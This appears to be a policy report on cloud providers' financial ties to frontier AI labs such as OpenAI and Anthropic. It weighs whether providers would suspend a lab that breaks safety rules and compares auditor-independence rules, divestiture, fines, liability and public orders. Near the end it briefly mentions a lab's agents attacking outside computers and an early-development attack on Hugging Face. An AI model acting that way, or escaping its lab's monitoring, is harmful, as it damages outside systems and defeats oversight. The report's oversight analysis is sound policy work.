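
| Gatekeeper | Main product | What it does about a problem | How outsiders can check its judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor | Audits | Reports it to the regulator | Measure the same pollutants again |
| Rating agency | Credit ratings | Gives a lower rating | See how often borrowers default |
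| Company auditor | Audits, often with consulting | Warns investors in its report | See whether the company fails or has to correct its accounts |
| Cloud provider | Computing power | Restricts or stops the service | No standard method |

DeAngelo's argument gives less reason to trust a cloud provider than an auditor. An auditor that hides violations damages the product it sells. Azure's customers want reliable computing at a good price, so few would leave because Microsoft had been too lenient with OpenAI, and some might prefer a provider that rarely cuts anyone off.

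Microsoft earned about $308 billion from customers other than OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Suppose, as in the audit example, that its leniency toward OpenAI had a 10% chance of becoming public and that 5% of its other business would then leave. Its expected loss would be roughly $1.5 billion of annual revenue, less than the roughly $2 billion of business it would lose by suspending OpenAI for a month. If only 0.5% would leave, which seems more realistic, the expected loss falls to about $150 million. Providers also appear to face little legal liability for a lab's accidents, so the risk of lawsuits wouldn't make up the difference.

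The labs are also unusually important customers, and OpenAI probably brings in most of Microsoft's AI revenue. The auditors that Reynolds and Francis studied could lose one client and still have a large audit practice. Cloud providers may therefore not resist pressure from the labs, even though large accounting firms seem to have resisted pressure from their clients.

Efing and Hau's results on complexity probably apply to providers. The researchers in Gujarat could catch a dishonest auditor by measuring the same pollutants a few days later. Deciding whether a lab has tested a model adequately requires much more judgement, and specialists may honestly disagree. A provider can therefore more easily accept a weak explanation from a valued customer without anyone being able to prove the provider wrong. The results for the boom years are also relevant, because AI revenue is growing quickly and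 no lab has yet had an accident that ruined it.

But a rating agency can favour a customer by raising its rating slightly, which does the agency no immediate harm and which few people will notice. A provider either suspends a lab's service or doesn't, so we can't use the size of the bias in credit ratings to estimate how often a provider would refuse to act. A provider's bias is more likely to affect smaller decisions, such as how many warnings to give or whether a lab has fixed a problem. Moody's 71-day delay in downgrading its shareholders' companies is a plausible model for this.

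A going-concern opinion is more like a suspension, because the auditor must decide whether to issue it and issuing it can seriously hurt the client. The accounting studies are therefore good evidence that a gatekeeper can take a drastic step against a customer who pays it well. But an auditor is paid for the audit that includes the warning and may keep the client afterward, whereas a cloud provider that suspends a lab interrupts its own sales.

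The companies that supplied Gujarat's factories with electricity resemble cloud providers more closely than the auditors do. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had utilities disconnected at least once at about 10% of the plants. An electricity company would normally rather keep selling power to a factory, just as Microsoft would rather keep selling computing to OpenAI. But the electricity company didn't have to measure the pollution or decide whether the factory deserved to be cut off. Duflo and colleagues didn't study how willingly the electricity companies obeyed, and a single textile plant would matter far less to one of them than OpenAI does to Microsoft. Still, this suggests that a supplier with a financial interest in its customer can carry out a sanction if somebody else finds the violation and gives the order.

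## Rules that limit or expose the financial ties

The accounting firms that stood up to large clients had an advantage over cloud providers because the law barred them from owning any part of those clients. Auditor independence rules are among the most detailed attempts to keep a paid gatekeeper honest by limiting its financial ties, so they are a useful standard for judging cloud providers' ties to the labs.

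### How close an auditor may get to a client

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, decides which auditors count as independent of the companies they check. Under the rule in SEC (2021), an auditor isn't independent if it has any direct investment in a client, including stocks, bonds, notes and options. Even a single share is enough. Most loans between the auditor and the client also end its independence.

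Amazon would fail this test. The rule makes no exception for non-voting shares, so Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic and its convertible notes would both count. An auditor who inherits a client's shares must dispose of them within 30 days of being free to sell, while Amazon must hold its shares for at least six months after Anthropic's listing.

According to SEC staff guidance in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*, an auditor may appear to have a direct interest in a client's results if the client leaves large fees unpaid for a long time. The $7.2 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft in September 2026 may be ordinary billing, but it still gives Microsoft an interest in OpenAI's financial health.

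The SEC also looks for more general warning signs, such as a shared financial interest, an auditor checking its own work, or an auditor acting as the client's advocate. All of these apply to Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, would be judging models it has already built into its own products, and filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

Other rules limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The European Union set its limits in a 2014 regulation. The international ethics code for accountants has similar limits, set out in the International Federation of Accountants' *Revisions to the Fee-Related Provisions*. Both sets of limits are strictest for "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers.

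| Rule | Client's share of the auditor's total fees | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, public-interest clients | Over 15% in each of three consecutive years | The auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. If the share stays above 15%, the auditor can continue for two more years at most. |
| International code, public-interest clients | Over 15% for two consecutive years | The auditor must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it gives its opinion. After five consecutive years it must leave. |
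| International code, other clients | Over 30% for five consecutive years | The auditor must consider an outside review, but doesn't have to leave. |

The EU also limits what an auditor can earn from a client for consulting and other permitted services. After three years of such work, those fees can't exceed 70% of the average audit fee. The international code lets an auditor stay beyond five years if a regulator or professional body agrees that this is in the public interest, for example because no other firm could do the audit. An outside accountant must then review each audit.

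Microsoft as a whole would pass the 15% test. OpenAI provided 7% of its revenue in the year to June 2026 and about 11% in the following quarter. If Microsoft's other revenue stayed the same, OpenAI would reach 15% when its payments rose from $10 billion a quarter to about $14.5 billion. But if we count only the division that contains Azure, OpenAI's share may already be as high as 17%. CoreWeave's two largest customers provide 30% and 24% of its revenue, both well over the limit.

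### Why the audit rules don't fit a supplier

A company whose auditor resigns can hire another and keep operating. But if a rule required a cloud provider to stop serving a lab because the provider depended too much on its spending, the lab would lose its computing power even if it had done nothing unsafe. The rule would impose the harshest available sanction on a lab just for being a large customer.

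A percentage limit would also favour the largest providers. Microsoft earned about $308 billion from customers other than OpenAI in its 2026 financial year, so it could have sold OpenAI about $54 billion of services, roughly $30 billion more than it did, before OpenAI made up 15% of its revenue. A provider with $5 billion of other revenue would reach that limit after selling OpenAI less than $1 billion of services. Labs would therefore have to buy more from the hyperscalers, which own shares in them.

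The audit limits also work slowly. If OpenAI passed 15% of Microsoft's revenue in the 2027 financial year and stayed there, the international code wouldn't require Microsoft to step down until 2031. That delay may be acceptable for auditing accounts, but labs release new models every few months.

A regulator could adopt the outside review without the duty to leave. Once a lab accounted for more than 15% of a provider's revenue, an outside reviewer would have to check the provider's decisions about that lab's safety breaches, but the lab would keep its access to the provider's computers.

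### What UK competition law examined

Competition authorities can sometimes block or undo an investment. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed three of the partnerships in 2024 and 2025 to determine whether the investor had gained control over the lab's commercial decisions. That question has little to do with whether the investor would enforce a safety requirement.

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor with "material influence" can affect a company's policy, one with "de facto control" can decide it, and one with a controlling interest has legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control or moves it to a higher one. The deal must also meet a size test, and the CMA normally has four months to act after the deal is completed or becomes public.

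The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened the OpenAI case in December 2023 because Microsoft seemed to have helped Sam Altman return as chief executive. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA hadn't investigated then because OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK, and by 2023 it was too late to review the 2019 change. The CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not.

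The decision is still useful evidence of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. The CMA read both companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft could use its supply of computing power to exert "a high degree of influence". It also found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. This supports the view that Microsoft helped to defeat the board, although OpenAI's staff and executives had put pressure on the board too.

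Microsoft was using its influence over OpenAI for business. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company that competed with one of Microsoft's products, and the collaboration didn't go ahead. The CMA's published decision leaves out Microsoft's answer, so we can't be sure that Microsoft stopped the collaboration. Safety comes up in the decision only where OpenAI says that it alone decides how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. A provider evidently can put pressure on a lab, but the CMA wasn't looking for cases where Microsoft did so over safety.

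According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside the CMA's powers in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold and the two companies together didn't supply 25% of any UK market. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, and it didn't discuss safety enforcement. It did say that computing contracts and rights to be consulted can contribute to material influence, even though Amazon's notes converted into non-voting shares.

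Anthropic would now pass the UK's turnover threshold, since raised to £100 million, in a single quarter if just 1% of its sales were in the UK. The CMA would still need a new deal that increased Amazon's influence before it could review the partnership.

Google's case ended in November 2024. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* reports that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. The law firm Weil explains that the CMA relied especially on Anthropic's computing and distribution agreements with Google not being exclusive. Verdict lists the other factors the CMA considered, including Google's consultation rights and its funding, and none concerns safety.

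These decisions show that competition policy and safety enforcement can conflict. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI get more of its computing elsewhere, which helped persuade the CMA that Microsoft didn't control OpenAI. The same change made it easier for OpenAI to avoid a suspension by Microsoft.

A safety clause might create a problem under competition law. The CMA treats a partner's right to approve a lab's commercial activities as a possible source of control. If Amazon gained the right to veto the release of an unsafe model, the CMA could plausibly treat that as material influence over Anthropic. A government that wants providers to have such rights should clarify how merger law applies to those rights.

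### The US proposal to make Google sell

In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search. That November the US Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies that included making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, among them Anthropic. They were worried that Google would use those stakes to control products that might replace search engines.

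In March 2025 the US Justice Department and a group of states dropped their proposal, made in their search antitrust case against Google, to force the company to sell its stakes in AI companies. They said a forced sale could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta restricted Google's exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He didn't make Google sell its Chrome browser or its Anthropic shares.

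The legal test was whether a remedy would restore competition in search, not whether Google would police Anthropic. The outcome was therefore not a judgment that Google's stake is harmless. Because the case concerned Google's own conduct in search, a future regulator also couldn't use the same argument to make Microsoft sell its OpenAI shares.

The Federal Trade Commission's staff study described the partnerships but did not require any changes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft still held their stakes when Anthropic listed in November 2026, so no US inquiry had forced a sale by then. The three UK decisions came before OpenAI's reorganisation and Anthropic's listing, and none covers the contracts in force in late 2026.

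### Making providers sell their stakes

Forcing a provider to sell its stake in a lab (divestiture) would remove the provider's direct interest in the lab's share price. The table applies this to the earlier example of Microsoft and OpenAI, with the same assumptions about an accident and a one-month suspension.

| Microsoft's stake in OpenAI | What an accident would cost Microsoft on its shares | What a one-month suspension would cost Microsoft |
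|---|---|---|
| 27% | $115 billion | $13.5 billion |
| 5% | $21 billion | $4.1 billion |
| None | $0 | $2 billion |

If Microsoft sold its stake in OpenAI, suspending the lab would cost it much less. But without penalties or liability, Microsoft would then have no financial reason to suspend OpenAI, so divestiture alone could easily make enforcement less likely.

It would work much better alongside penalties. If OpenAI skipped a test and the model turned out to be harmless, an expected penalty of $2 billion, rather than $13.5 billion, would be enough to make Microsoft act. The smaller penalty would probably be easier for legislators to pass and for courts to impose.

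Divestiture would leave the cloud business in place. OpenAI would still pay Microsoft for computing and give it a share of revenue, and Microsoft would still have OpenAI's orders in its backlog. For a provider like CoreWeave, cloud revenue may be the main problem anyway. Divestiture would also remove a restraint on Google, because without a stake in Anthropic it would lose less by suspending the lab unfairly.

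A quick sale would be hard to arrange. Amazon's shares and notes amount to about 3.5 billion Anthropic shares, and Google has nearly 1.8 billion more. That total is more than five times the number Anthropic sold in its listing. If investors expected that many shares to reach the market within a few months, the price would very likely fall, hurting Anthropic's other shareholders and making it more expensive for the company to raise money. A regulator could reduce the damage by allowing several years for the sale.

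The labs would also lose a source of capital. Hindustan Times reports that before the listing Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and Amazon $18 billion, and that the two had committed up to $35 billion more. Google's purchase in the private sale has since used $10 billion of that commitment, leaving up to $25 billion. Anthropic could probably manage without the rest now, since it raised over $80 billion in its listing, but a new lab might need investment from providers. A general ban on providers owning shares in labs could therefore protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already received such investment, from younger competitors.

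Forcing a provider to sell its stake might also cut off some safety information. The CMA notes that Amazon obtained its rights to consult and advise Anthropic in connection with its investment. If Amazon had to sell, Anthropic might cancel those rights. A regulator could avoid this by requiring labs to put information rights in their cloud contracts, so that a provider would learn about a missing test even if it owned no shares.

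### Caps and shares without votes

Amazon and Google can each waive the cap on their own stake, Hindustan Times reports, so the existing limits give the public little protection. A regulator would need to set a fixed cap and count convertible notes towards it.

Reducing a stake has the same effects as divestiture, but smaller. In the example, cutting Microsoft's stake from 27% to 5% reduces what it would lose from either a suspension or an accident. The provider still has some reason to worry about disasters, and the lab can still raise some money from the provider.

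Taking away an investor's votes does much less. The provider can no longer use them to push a lab towards faster growth, but it still profits from that growth, and it loses a mild way of objecting to the lab's conduct. Non-voting shares are a sensible response to the fear that Amazon will run Anthropic, but they do almost nothing about the fear that Amazon will be too lenient with it.

Capping an investor's profit is more promising. The CMA describes how OpenAI once limited investors' returns to a multiple of their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. Suppose a provider invested $10 billion and could receive at most ten times that, or $100 billion. Without the cap, its share of the lab would be worth $150 billion. If a suspension reduced that to $140 billion, the provider would lose nothing on its investment, because it would still be due $100 billion. If an accident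 halved the share to $75 billion, the provider would lose $25 billion.

A profit cap can thus make enforcement cheap for the provider while still exposing it to losses from a disaster. If the suspension also cost the provider $2 billion in business, suspending would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of the accident by at least 8 percentage points, compared with 16 without the cap.

A profit cap weakens a provider's interest in a lab's growth only once the lab is valuable enough for the cap to matter. Investors also dislike giving up their largest gains. The CMA reports that OpenAI planned its reorganisation so that it could raise money on more conventional terms, which suggests that the cap had become an obstacle. If a government imposed profit caps on every lab, no single lab would be at a competitive disadvantage, but investors might put their money into something else.

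### Separating investment from enforcement

A provider could keep its shares and its contracts but give safety decisions to staff who have nothing to do with either. The international ethics code has similar measures for auditors. To reduce pressure from an important client, IFAC suggests having the audit reviewed by someone who didn't work on it, and making sure that a partner's pay doesn't depend much on that client's fees.

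At Microsoft, for example, an enforcement team could report to a committee of the board instead of the head of Azure. Team members would get no bonuses for cloud sales, and managers responsible for the OpenAI account would have no say in promoting them. The team would record its reasons whenever it decided not to act, so an outsider could check them later.

This would remove some of the personal reasons for leniency. Many staff would still own Microsoft shares, but that probably matters less than it seems. Someone with $500,000 of Microsoft stock would lose $5,000 if a suspension lowered the share price by 1%, and could lose much more by annoying a powerful boss.

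Even if a separate team enforced the rules, the company and its chief executive would keep their own interests. Satya Nadella dealt with Altman's firing himself, and Andy Jassy personally told the White House about the flaw in Fable 5. It's hard to imagine either of them letting a separate team suspend a frontier lab without asking him first. Such a team is therefore more likely to improve smaller decisions, such as whether to send a warning or accept a lab's explanation, than the decision to shut off an account.

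A strict barrier could also keep useful information from the people who need it. For example, Microsoft engineers working with OpenAI might be the first to notice that a test was missing. The barrier should let them tell the enforcement team, but stop the team from passing the lab's secrets to people who develop or sell competing products. Labs might then share more about their tests, because they would worry less about helping a rival. This is by far the cheapest of these options, because a provider could do it without selling any shares or losing a customer.

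### Publishing the ties

Outsiders still have to piece together how much each provider depends on a lab. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that brings in at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name it, so CoreWeave can use letters in place of customer names. If Microsoft had to sell its stake in OpenAI, OpenAI might no longer count as a related party. Microsoft could then probably stop publishing its revenue from OpenAI unless that revenue reached 10% of its total, and even then it would not have to name OpenAI.

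The international code for auditors goes further in one way by requiring an auditor that gets more than 15% of its fees from a public-interest client to disclose this to the people who oversee that client. The auditor must also tell them whether this is likely to continue and what safeguards it has applied.

A similar rule for cloud providers could require them to name each frontier lab they serve and publish its share of their revenue and backlog. They would also have to report everything they stood to gain or lose from the lab's value, including through notes. For safety, the contract terms matter just as much:

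- which breaches allow the provider to suspend service, and how much notice it must give
- whether the lab must still meet its minimum payments during a suspension
- who can waive the provider's right to suspend, and whether anyone outside the two companies must agree

Disclosure wouldn't remove the financial incentives. Microsoft would lose just as much by suspending OpenAI after publishing the figures as before. But regulators could use the figures to decide how large a penalty needed to be, and customers and journalists would know when a provider had ignored its own contract, which would increase the damage to its reputation.

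Publishing the figures could also weaken a provider's threat to suspend a lab, because a lab that knows exactly how much a suspension would cost the provider may conclude that it will never happen. Publishing the contract terms could strengthen the threat, because a provider would find it harder to quietly waive a suspension clause that the public had read. So if regulators had to choose, they should probably start with the terms.

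Amazon could publish the conditions under which it may suspend Anthropic without revealing its chip prices. The companies would object that their contracts contain commercial secrets, and some do. Anthropic blacked out revenue targets and capacity figures in the agreements it published, and the CMA removed large parts of its OpenAI decision at the companies' request.

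## Legal duties, liability and independent checks

Even if a provider sold all its shares in a lab and published every contract, it would still lose money by suspending the lab's service. Governments could leave the financial ties alone and make it expensive for the provider to do nothing. They could also let someone who doesn't profit from the lab decide whether to suspend service.

### A duty with penalties

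The most direct rule would require providers to suspend a lab that breaks a serious safety requirement, and would fine any provider that didn't. In the worked example, suspending OpenAI for a month would cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion. If the suspension cut the risk of a serious accident by 5 percentage points, it would save Microsoft an expected $5.8 billion on its shares. An expected penalty of about $7.8 billion would then be enough to make Microsoft act.

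The fine has to be larger if the provider might avoid it. The table shows the fine that would make Microsoft act, and what share of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026 it would be.

| Chance that Microsoft would have to pay | Fine needed if the suspension prevents no accident | Fine needed if it cuts the risk by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $13.5 billion (4%) | $7.8 billion (2%) |
| 50% | $27 billion (8%) | $15.5 billion (5%) |
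| 25% | $54 billion (16%) | $31 billion (9%) |
| 10% | $135 billion (41%) | $78 billion (23%) |

The fines in American AI laws apply to labs, not cloud providers, and are far smaller than Microsoft's loss in the example. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in Illinois and New York, and $1 million in California. Microsoft's loss would equal 4,500 fines of $3 million.

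The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a lab's worldwide annual revenue. For Microsoft, a fine of 3% would be about $10 billion. A fine that size would be enough in the right-hand column if Microsoft thought there was at least a 78% chance it would have to pay.

A percentage fine would work less well on a provider with only a few customers. For CoreWeave, 3% of annual revenue would be roughly $440 million, which is a little more than one month's revenue from its largest customer but about a tenth of a year's revenue from that customer. CoreWeave might therefore suspend the customer briefly to avoid the fine, but risk the fine if it thought a suspension would make the customer leave for good.

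Making a penalty more certain is probably easier than making it huge. A regulator would struggle to prove that Microsoft should have known one of OpenAI's tests was inadequate, but it could easily check whether Microsoft had asked for an audit certificate before supplying the machines for a large training run. The law could therefore give providers a few specific duties, such as keeping usage records, refusing new capacity to a lab without a current certificate, and obeying an official order within a set time. A provider might still accept a valid certificate when its own engineers had seen something alarming, so it would also need a duty to report what they saw.

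Penalties can also apply to executives personally. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive of a listed company to certify its accounts, and a chief executive who knowingly certifies false ones can go to prison. A similar requirement for safety duties might influence an executive whose shareholders would willingly pay a fine. It could also make executives too cautious, because they would be punished for missing a breach but not for suspending a lab unnecessarily.

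### Making providers pay for accidents

A government could instead make providers pay part of the damage when a lab they serve causes an accident. Suppose again that an accident would do $1 trillion of damage to the public. If Microsoft paid none of it, a suspension would have to cut the risk by about 12 percentage points to be worthwhile for Microsoft. Paying a tenth would lower that threshold to about 6 points, and paying a third would lower it to about 3, roughly where a suspension becomes worthwhile for OpenAI's shareholders and the public together. Full liability would lower it to 1.2 points and make Microsoft overcautious.

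So partial liability may work better than full liability, although no legislature could calculate the right share in advance. Legislatures would still need penalties, because without them a provider has no reason to act on a breach that has already proved harmless.

The US has tried something similar with banks. A 1980 environmental law known as CERCLA, or Superfund, requires the companies responsible for a contaminated site to pay to clean it up. A company with only a modest part in the pollution could have to pay the whole bill, which averaged $30 million in 1995 (Bellon 2021, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*). The law exempted lenders that held a claim on the property only to secure a loan.

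In 1990 a federal appeals court narrowed that exemption in *United States v. Fleet Factors*, a case about a finance company that had lent to a cloth-printing business in Georgia. The court held that a secured lender could be liable if it had the capacity to influence how the borrower handled its waste. The same year, another appeals court declined to follow this reading, according to *Environmental Management and the Financial Community*.

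Lenders protested that they would have to avoid whole industries. Leas and Hannaman (2025), in *Managing Lender Liability*, quote a warning that banks would lend less, old industrial land would stay abandoned and more borrowers would go bankrupt. Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991), in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability*, reported that environmental liability was already having a major effect on lending, making loans harder or more expensive to get in many industries.

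In 1996 Congress gave secured lenders a safe harbour, making them liable only if they took part in running the borrower's business day to day. Lenders have since used the law successfully in court, according to *Section 8 Lender Liability* (2007).

Economists disagreed about how this change would affect pollution. Lower liability makes loans cheaper, so a factory might borrow more and spend some of it on cleaner equipment. But a bank that no longer pays for spills has less reason to check on the factory. Bellon tested which effect was larger by comparing factories in the states covered by the *Fleet Factors* ruling with factories elsewhere in the US, before and after 1996.

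Pollution got worse where lenders' liability had fallen most. Compared with the other factories, those in the *Fleet Factors* states increased their on-site pollution by 13.7% and were 17.5% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation. Production didn't change, so higher output doesn't explain the increase. Air emissions from chimneys, which Superfund didn't cover, didn't change either. The effect was strongest for firms close to bankruptcy and for the most toxic chemicals, which a liable lender would have watched most closely.

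This is good but indirect evidence that liability made lenders monitor more. In the 2021 draft, Bellon lacked comprehensive data on the firms' loans and inferred monitoring mostly from the pattern of pollution. A newer version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), finds that factories whose lenders faced less liability cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%. It also finds that lenders facing more liability charged more, and may have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans. This supports the lenders' complaint about the cost of credit, but the effects on production and employment were small.

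Whether a financier monitors or keeps its distance probably depends on what makes it liable. Under the *Fleet Factors* rule, a lender could be liable for a borrower's waste just because it had the power to influence the borrower, so ignoring the waste didn't protect it. After 1996, a lender was safest if it stayed out of the borrower's business.

A law on cloud providers could make the same mistake. If Microsoft were liable because it had staff inside OpenAI or a right to be consulted, it could avoid liability by giving these up, and would then know less about OpenAI's safety work. If liability instead depended on supplying more than a set amount of computing power, Microsoft could avoid it only by giving up one of its largest customers, so it would more likely keep OpenAI as a customer and monitor it closely.

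But frontier labs are harder to influence than indebted factories. Bellon found larger effects at heavily indebted firms, which couldn't easily find other funding. Anthropic has plenty of cash and credit, so it could resist a demanding provider for longer.

Liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay. Microsoft might survive a claim for $100 billion, but a small cloud provider would go bankrupt long before it had paid, so it would ignore any damage beyond what it could pay. That would let it charge a lab less than Microsoft would for the same service. A government could prevent this by making every provider above a certain size carry insurance or post a bond, as some environmental rules require of polluters.

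### Acting on a public order

Even with penalties and liability, the provider still has to judge its own customer. Under a public trigger, a regulator or court would find the violation and order every provider to restrict the lab's service. US financial sanctions already work this way. The Treasury publishes a list of people and companies, and banks must freeze the property of anyone on it, whether or not they agree. Similarly, Gujarat's pollution regulator had the electricity companies there disconnect a factory.

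No US agency appears to have this power over an American lab on general safety grounds. The Commerce Department sent its June 2026 order about Fable 5 to Anthropic, not to Anthropic's cloud providers, and based it on rules about foreign access. The table shows how a public trigger could work and how a reluctant provider could interfere with it.

| Step | Who would be responsible | How a provider could interfere |
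|---|---|---|
| Detecting the breach | The lab, its auditors, whistleblowers, and providers that hold usage records | Keep poor records, or say nothing about what its engineers noticed |
| Deciding what to do | A regulator, after hearing from the lab | Exaggerate the disruption to other customers |
| Restricting service | Every provider that serves the lab | Read the order narrowly, obey slowly, or warn the lab so that it can move its work first |
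| Hearing an appeal | A court, which could change or lift the order | Pay for or support a weak appeal to gain time |

For detection, the regulator would need usage records from all of a lab's providers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already requires labs to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It places no similar duty on cloud providers, even though a provider might be the first to notice a lab's agents attacking outside computers.

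The regulator's order should specify what must stop, such as one training run, one model or the whole account, and what the lab must do to get its service back. The regulator would normally hear from the lab before issuing the order. In an emergency it could act at once, but the order should then expire within days unless a judge extends it. Similarly, when a US court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order usually lasts no more than 14 days.

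Because the order would bind every provider, the lab couldn't avoid it by switching providers. If a provider obeyed the order, the law could protect it from claims for breach of contract. The law should also specify whether the lab must keep making minimum payments while its service is off.

If the order covered the lab's whole account, disobedience would be easy to detect, because everyone could see whether ChatGPT was still online. The chance of having to pay the fine would then be close to 100%, the most favourable row in the penalty table. The $13.5 billion cost of a month's suspension is $450 million a day, so a fine of that size for each day of delay would remove Microsoft's financial reason to stall.

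An order against one training run would be much harder to check. The provider might be the only party outside the lab that knew which machines were running the job, and it would still lose money by stopping the run. Microsoft's response to the Pentagon's label on Anthropic has shown that the company will read an inconvenient order as narrowly as the wording allows. The regulator would therefore need the right to send its own inspectors into data centres and the power to punish false reports separately from delays.

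A mistaken suspension would be expensive. In the worked example, a one-month suspension takes $42.6 billion off OpenAI's value, which is more than most agencies could pay in compensation. Without compensation, a lab could suffer enormous losses because an official misread a test, but if the government had to pay in full, regulators might never dare to issue an order. A fast appeal would help more than compensation because it could prevent most of the damage.

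### Who would find the violation

A public order depends on somebody finding a breach. In 2026 several governments and labs set up new checks, all of them aimed at the labs:

- Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. Latham & Watkins calls it the first US law to require large AI developers to have independent audits.
- California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September, SB 813 and AB 1405.
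- Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September.
- The European Commission gained powers in August to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those from OpenAI and Anthropic.
- Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

| Check | Who chooses and pays the checker | Who receives the findings | What happens after a bad result |
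|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The lab | The lab, which must publish a redacted report and send it to the state | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the lab broke the law or its own safety framework |
| California SB 813, criteria due by 2028 | The state approves auditors, and a lab may hire and pay one | Normally the lab | No set penalty for the lab |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Normally the company under audit, from a state register | The company under audit | No set penalty for the company, but a dishonest auditor can lose its registration |
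| White House accord | The lab | The lab's internal team and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, which can do the work itself or appoint experts | The Commission | Fines of up to 3% of revenue, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Embedded evaluators | The lab chooses, and either the lab or the evaluator pays | The lab and, within limits, the public | No legal penalty |

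None of these requires a company to check a lab or cut it off just because the company rents it computing power. The closest is a clause in the Illinois bill that fines anyone who deploys a large lab's model in the state without a current registration. The clause might cover a cloud company that resells the model, but the fine is only $1,000 a day.

### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois has the strictest American rules. From January 2028, a lab with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must have an audit every year. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

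The lab still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so this resembles the system that failed in Gujarat. Illinois already plans to charge large labs for the cost of administering the law. It could collect audit fees in the same way, assign each lab an auditor and pay other experts to recheck some of the auditors' work.

The audit is also narrow. The auditor must report whether the lab has "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following a safety framework that the lab wrote itself, so a lab with an undemanding framework could pass. A $3 million fine for failing would equal less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its late-2026 rate.

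Illinois would also learn little about the cloud companies' stakes. Under the state Senate's version of the bill, a private lab would have to name anyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded lab would have to name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to name Microsoft as long as OpenAI stayed private, but Anthropic wouldn't have to name Amazon or Google.

California's SB 813 creates a list of approved "independent verification organizations", which labs are not required to hire. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to set the criteria for approval, including rules on conflicts of interest, by January 2028. Each approved organization must report to the state every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it need not report on the labs it has examined.

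A lab might hire a state-approved auditor anyway, because in a lawsuit over harm, a court must treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. Cloud providers could also require such an audit in their contracts. For example, Microsoft could refuse to deliver OpenAI's next batch of machines until the auditor had finished the audit, and Microsoft wouldn't have to judge the tests itself.

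From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws to register, and it lets members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could give a lab a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ended, unless the more general ban on conflicts of interest prevented it.

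### The accord and the EU's powers

The White House accord is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. At a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

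SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended that meeting, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Google's commitments concern the models it develops, so the accord doesn't require Google to do anything about Anthropic. A board committee might persuade a lab to delay a release, but its members owe their duties to the lab and its shareholders.

Companies that sign the accord will meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. Those lawsuits make a suspension agreed among cloud providers look even riskier.

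The EU has by far the strongest powers. The Commission can demand documents from a lab and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the lab to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the lab. Anthropic had revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on that year's revenue could exceed $1 billion. The lab can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

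This is almost a complete public trigger, but the orders go to the lab. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives regulators no power to order Azure or Google Cloud to cut off a lab that disobeys. A lab could also leave the European market and keep training the same model in the US.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage couldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. It also says that many risks depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model is running. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the Hugging Face example is convincing.

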